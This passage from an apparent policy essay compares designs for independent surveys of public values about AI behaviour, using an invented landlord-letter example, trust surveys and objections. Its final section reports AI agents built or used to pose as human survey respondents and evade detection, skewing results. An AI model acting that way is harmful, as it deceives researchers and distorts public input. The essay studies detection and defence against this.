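Rival surveys are also cheap. Few organisations could collect the prices behind the CPI, but a university can ask several hundred people about AI. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, helped run a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025, and the assembly's report also draws on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). Outsiders can therefore check a company's survey by running their own, without the company's permission.

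Outside producers cannot reproduce a company's record of how people use its models. The company can see how often users make a request, and whether they leave after a model objects to it. What people do when a model criticises them may be quite different from what they tell a pollster they want. Official statisticians dealt with a similar problem by getting a legal right to administrative records. Conversations with AI can be far more private than tax returns, so an outside producer should get only totals from the company, not the conversations.

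On balance, the comparison supports outside checks, fixed release dates and access to usage data more strongly than it supports a single official survey of public values.

### Four possible designs

The table gives a strong version of each of four possible designs for separation, with terms adapted mostly from the rules for official statistics. None of these designs exists in full.

| | Company survey, fully published | Company survey with an outside auditor | Outside survey that companies pay for | Public or international body |
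|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company's board appoints the head of the survey team | The board appoints the head; a panel outside the company picks the auditor | A board without company staff appoints the head | An independent panel selects the head for a fixed term |
| Budget | The company sets it each year | The company pays for the survey; a shared fund pays the auditor | Several companies commit money to a shared fund for several years | One or more legislatures commit money for several years; companies pay nothing |
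| Questions | The company chooses, and participants can add some | The company chooses, and the auditor reports important omissions | The outside body chooses after hearing from companies and the public | The body chooses after an open consultation |
| Usage data | The company publishes totals | The auditor inspects the data in confidence | The contract guarantees totals | The law guarantees totals |
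| Release | The company announces the method and date before the survey starts | The same, with the auditor's opinion on the same day | The outside body decides, and companies see the results when the public does | The body decides, with no early access for companies or ministers |
| Departures from the findings | The company promises to explain them within three months | The same, and the auditor checks that the explanation describes the findings fairly | The contract requires an explanation within three months | The law requires an explanation within three months |

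An example shows how the designs differ in practice. A landlord asks an AI model to write a letter raising an elderly tenant's rent as far as the law allows. Should the model volunteer its moral disagreement? Suppose that the company's behaviour specification tells the model to write the letter without comment, and that a survey of the public gives these invented results:

- 45% want the model to write the letter and say nothing.
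- 40% want it to write the letter and add a sentence of concern.
- 15% want it to object before it writes anything.

The company can truthfully report that its rule is the most popular option, and a critic can just as truthfully report that 55% want the model to speak up. If 60% of the company's own users prefer silence, a survey of users alone would show majority support for its rule.

#### A company survey with full publication

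The company chooses the landlord's letter as its test case, surveys the public, and announces that its rule ranked first. Anyone can find the 55%, but only by downloading the data and looking for it. Nobody outside the company can make it ask about a harder case, such as a user who wants help hiding a defect from a buyer.

The company could make its survey more credible by protecting the survey team from interference by company managers. Lawfare has published a similar proposal for AI safety, in which internal units would report to the board instead of the chief executive, modeled on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. This kind of operational separation works only as long as the board supports it. The company could also voluntarily follow the UK statistics code, but nobody would regularly check that it did.

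#### A company survey with an outside auditor

An auditor can refuse to approve a summary that mentions only the 45%. It can also examine the usage data, and might find that few landlords leave when the model adds a sentence of concern. It can point out that the company tested only one case but can't add another. The shared fund matters because auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported pollution more truthfully when the factories did not choose or pay them.

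Outside auditing of AI companies is starting, though for other purposes. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has founded the think tank AVERI to promote independent audits of AI safety. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI will study what the standards should be and leave the audits to others. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those auditors are to examine the companies' internal controls, but not to check what the public wants from AI or whether a company has reported it fairly.

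#### An outside survey that companies pay for

Here the outside body writes the question about the landlord, adds the case of the hidden defect, and asks both users and non-users. It reports the 45%, the 55% and the 60% together, on a date it chose in advance. If the company keeps its rule, it has to explain why.

Companies have already paid for outside work of this kind. *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, describes an exercise in which around 1,000 people identified their priorities for governing AI. The organisers were one of ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), explains that CIP chose to work with OpenAI and Anthropic because few organisations have real power over AI, and public input has no effect unless it reaches them.

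However, a team that embarrasses its funder may not get another grant. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund, and cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about checkers who depend on the firms they check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no industry money should support the specifications that define a "safe" or "tested" model. Both proposals are about safety, but for surveys a common fund seems adequate, since rival surveys can expose a biased one and no company would control the money alone.

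#### A public or international body

A public body would ask much the same questions as an outside pollster, but it could legally require the company to share usage data and reply. The company could legitimately reply that many landlords have good reasons it can't see, so it will keep its rule but let users ask for moral comments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar duty to "consider, respond, and either adopt or justify deviations", though for principles that the public has helped to write.

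Citizens' assemblies are the usual model for public bodies in this field. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a report has recommended a permanent, properly resourced assembly for the UK. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a proposal for an independent global assembly, with core members chosen by lot from different countries. An assembly can consider a difficult question for days, but it is too small to estimate what a whole population thinks, so a public body measuring values would also need a survey.

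An international survey might find that 30% of people in one country and 70% in another want the model to comment on the rent. The average of 50% would describe neither country, so the body would have to publish results by country. The company would then have to decide whether its model should behave differently in each.

#### How far should the findings bind a company?

Ovadya and colleagues rank arrangements by how much power a company gives up. At the first level, where they place Collective Constitutional AI, a public process informs the company, which can interpret the result as it likes. At the second, the company carries out the result unless it uses a veto on terms it set in advance. At the third, the result is binding.

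A duty to explain falls somewhere between the first and second levels, which seems about right for surveys. The same answers about the landlord's letter support two opposite headlines, so a binding rule would give a lot of power to whoever chose the headline.

### Whom would the public trust?

Researchers have asked people whom they trust to govern AI, but apparently not whom they would trust to measure public values. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for RAND, a research organisation, in March and April 2025. Respondents were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership. Private firms and the US government each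 had moderate support.

In the same survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10. People who rated oversight as more important were more likely to favour a multinational partnership and less likely to favour private firms.

Most of the 40 members of the assembly that Zhang describes wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Anthropic's national survey also found much more trust in independent experts than in AI companies. People seem surer that companies shouldn't be in sole charge than about who should replace them. This fits a body shared by companies and public funders better than it fits a ministry or a company acting alone. But people might be happy for a university to run a survey without wanting it to operate an advanced AI system.

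### Objections to separation

A government could capture a public body, as Argentina's did with its statistics agency, INDEC, and use it to tell AI companies what "the public" wants. A new office that measures opinions about AI would have even less of a reputation to protect it than INDEC had. Governments also have their own interest in how models behave. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Abiri concludes from the dispute that such questions should not depend on the moral strength of one chief executive. The dispute is equally a reason not to let a defence ministry, or a government that supports it, run the survey.

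A fixed term for the public body's head and a budget that lasts several years would help, as they do for statistical offices, but a better protection is that anyone else could still run a survey. Companies should therefore keep running their own even if a public body exists, and the law should not give that body's figures special status.

Another objection is that outsiders know too little about AI to ask good questions. They might ask whether a model should report crimes when it has no way to report anything, as some participants did in 2023. Companies also know which problems come up. The division of labour between users and producers of official statistics would work here too. A company could propose questions and explain in public what its models can do, without choosing the final wording. It might still not want to reveal plans for unreleased models, so some of its own research would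 have to stay private.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI writes its Model Spec about three months ahead, while a public body might need a year to consult on its questions. Ovadya and colleagues worry about a system whose legitimacy depends on "the slowest-moving actor". But opinions about whether a model should criticise a landlord probably change more slowly than the models do, so an annual survey could cover such questions. For new features, companies could run quick surveys and publish the results. A standing panel of respondents would also save time, since the body wouldn't have to recruit people for every question.

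Independence could also make the results look more precise than they are. An official statement that "55% of the public wants AI to voice moral disagreement" sounds like a fact about the country, though a different example in the survey question might have produced 35%. Publishing the results for several wordings together and not combining the answers into a single index of agreement with a company's specification would each make this dependence on wording easier to see.

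Companies might still use a respectable survey to make their decisions look more democratic than they are. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls this "legitimacy-washing" and cites research in China that found legal form alone made even controversial policies, such as online censorship, seem more legitimate. An independent survey could have the same effect if the company ignored its results. That risk is smaller when the company has to explain publicly why it departed from the results.

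### Survey answers written by AI

Separation does not solve the problem of AI models answering surveys in place of people. An independent pollster may recruit from the same online panels as an AI company and get the same false respondents.

AI-written answers are a particular problem in surveys about AI, because they may reflect the rules the models learned in training. In the landlord example, 45% of people want the model to say nothing. Suppose AI models write 16% of the answers, and 80% of those support silence because the models were trained to follow that rule. The survey will then report 50.6% for silence (0.84 × 45 + 0.16 × 80), which turns a minority into a majority. If models write 1% of the answers, the result is 45.4% and the error hardly matters.

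Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI chatbots pose to online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection. A later study, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, looked for such respondents in practice. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey suppliers, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

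Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded that study and built the detection tool. In a test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the outcome and would not let outsiders test the tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) similarly criticized him for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Outsiders can't fully check either side's work.

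Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an AI agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform and repeatedly takes surveys without human help. The last would do the most damage, but they see no good evidence that it is common. Help from chatbots is more widespread. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in online jobs that involve a lot of writing. People might use a chatbot to answer open-ended questions about values, which are the questions that best reveal what people mean by a word such as "truthful".

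Pollsters can reduce the problem. In experiments reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often identified themselves and declined to answer surveys meant for people. The paper recommends asking directly about AI use and recording keystrokes. But these methods may not work for long. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

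A more dependable solution is to select addresses at random and interview people face to face, as large official surveys have long done. This costs far more than an online panel, and the Labour Force Survey shows how hard it has become to get people to take part. A public body with protected funding could afford to do it for a few important questions, and other pollsters could compare their online results with those from the interviews.
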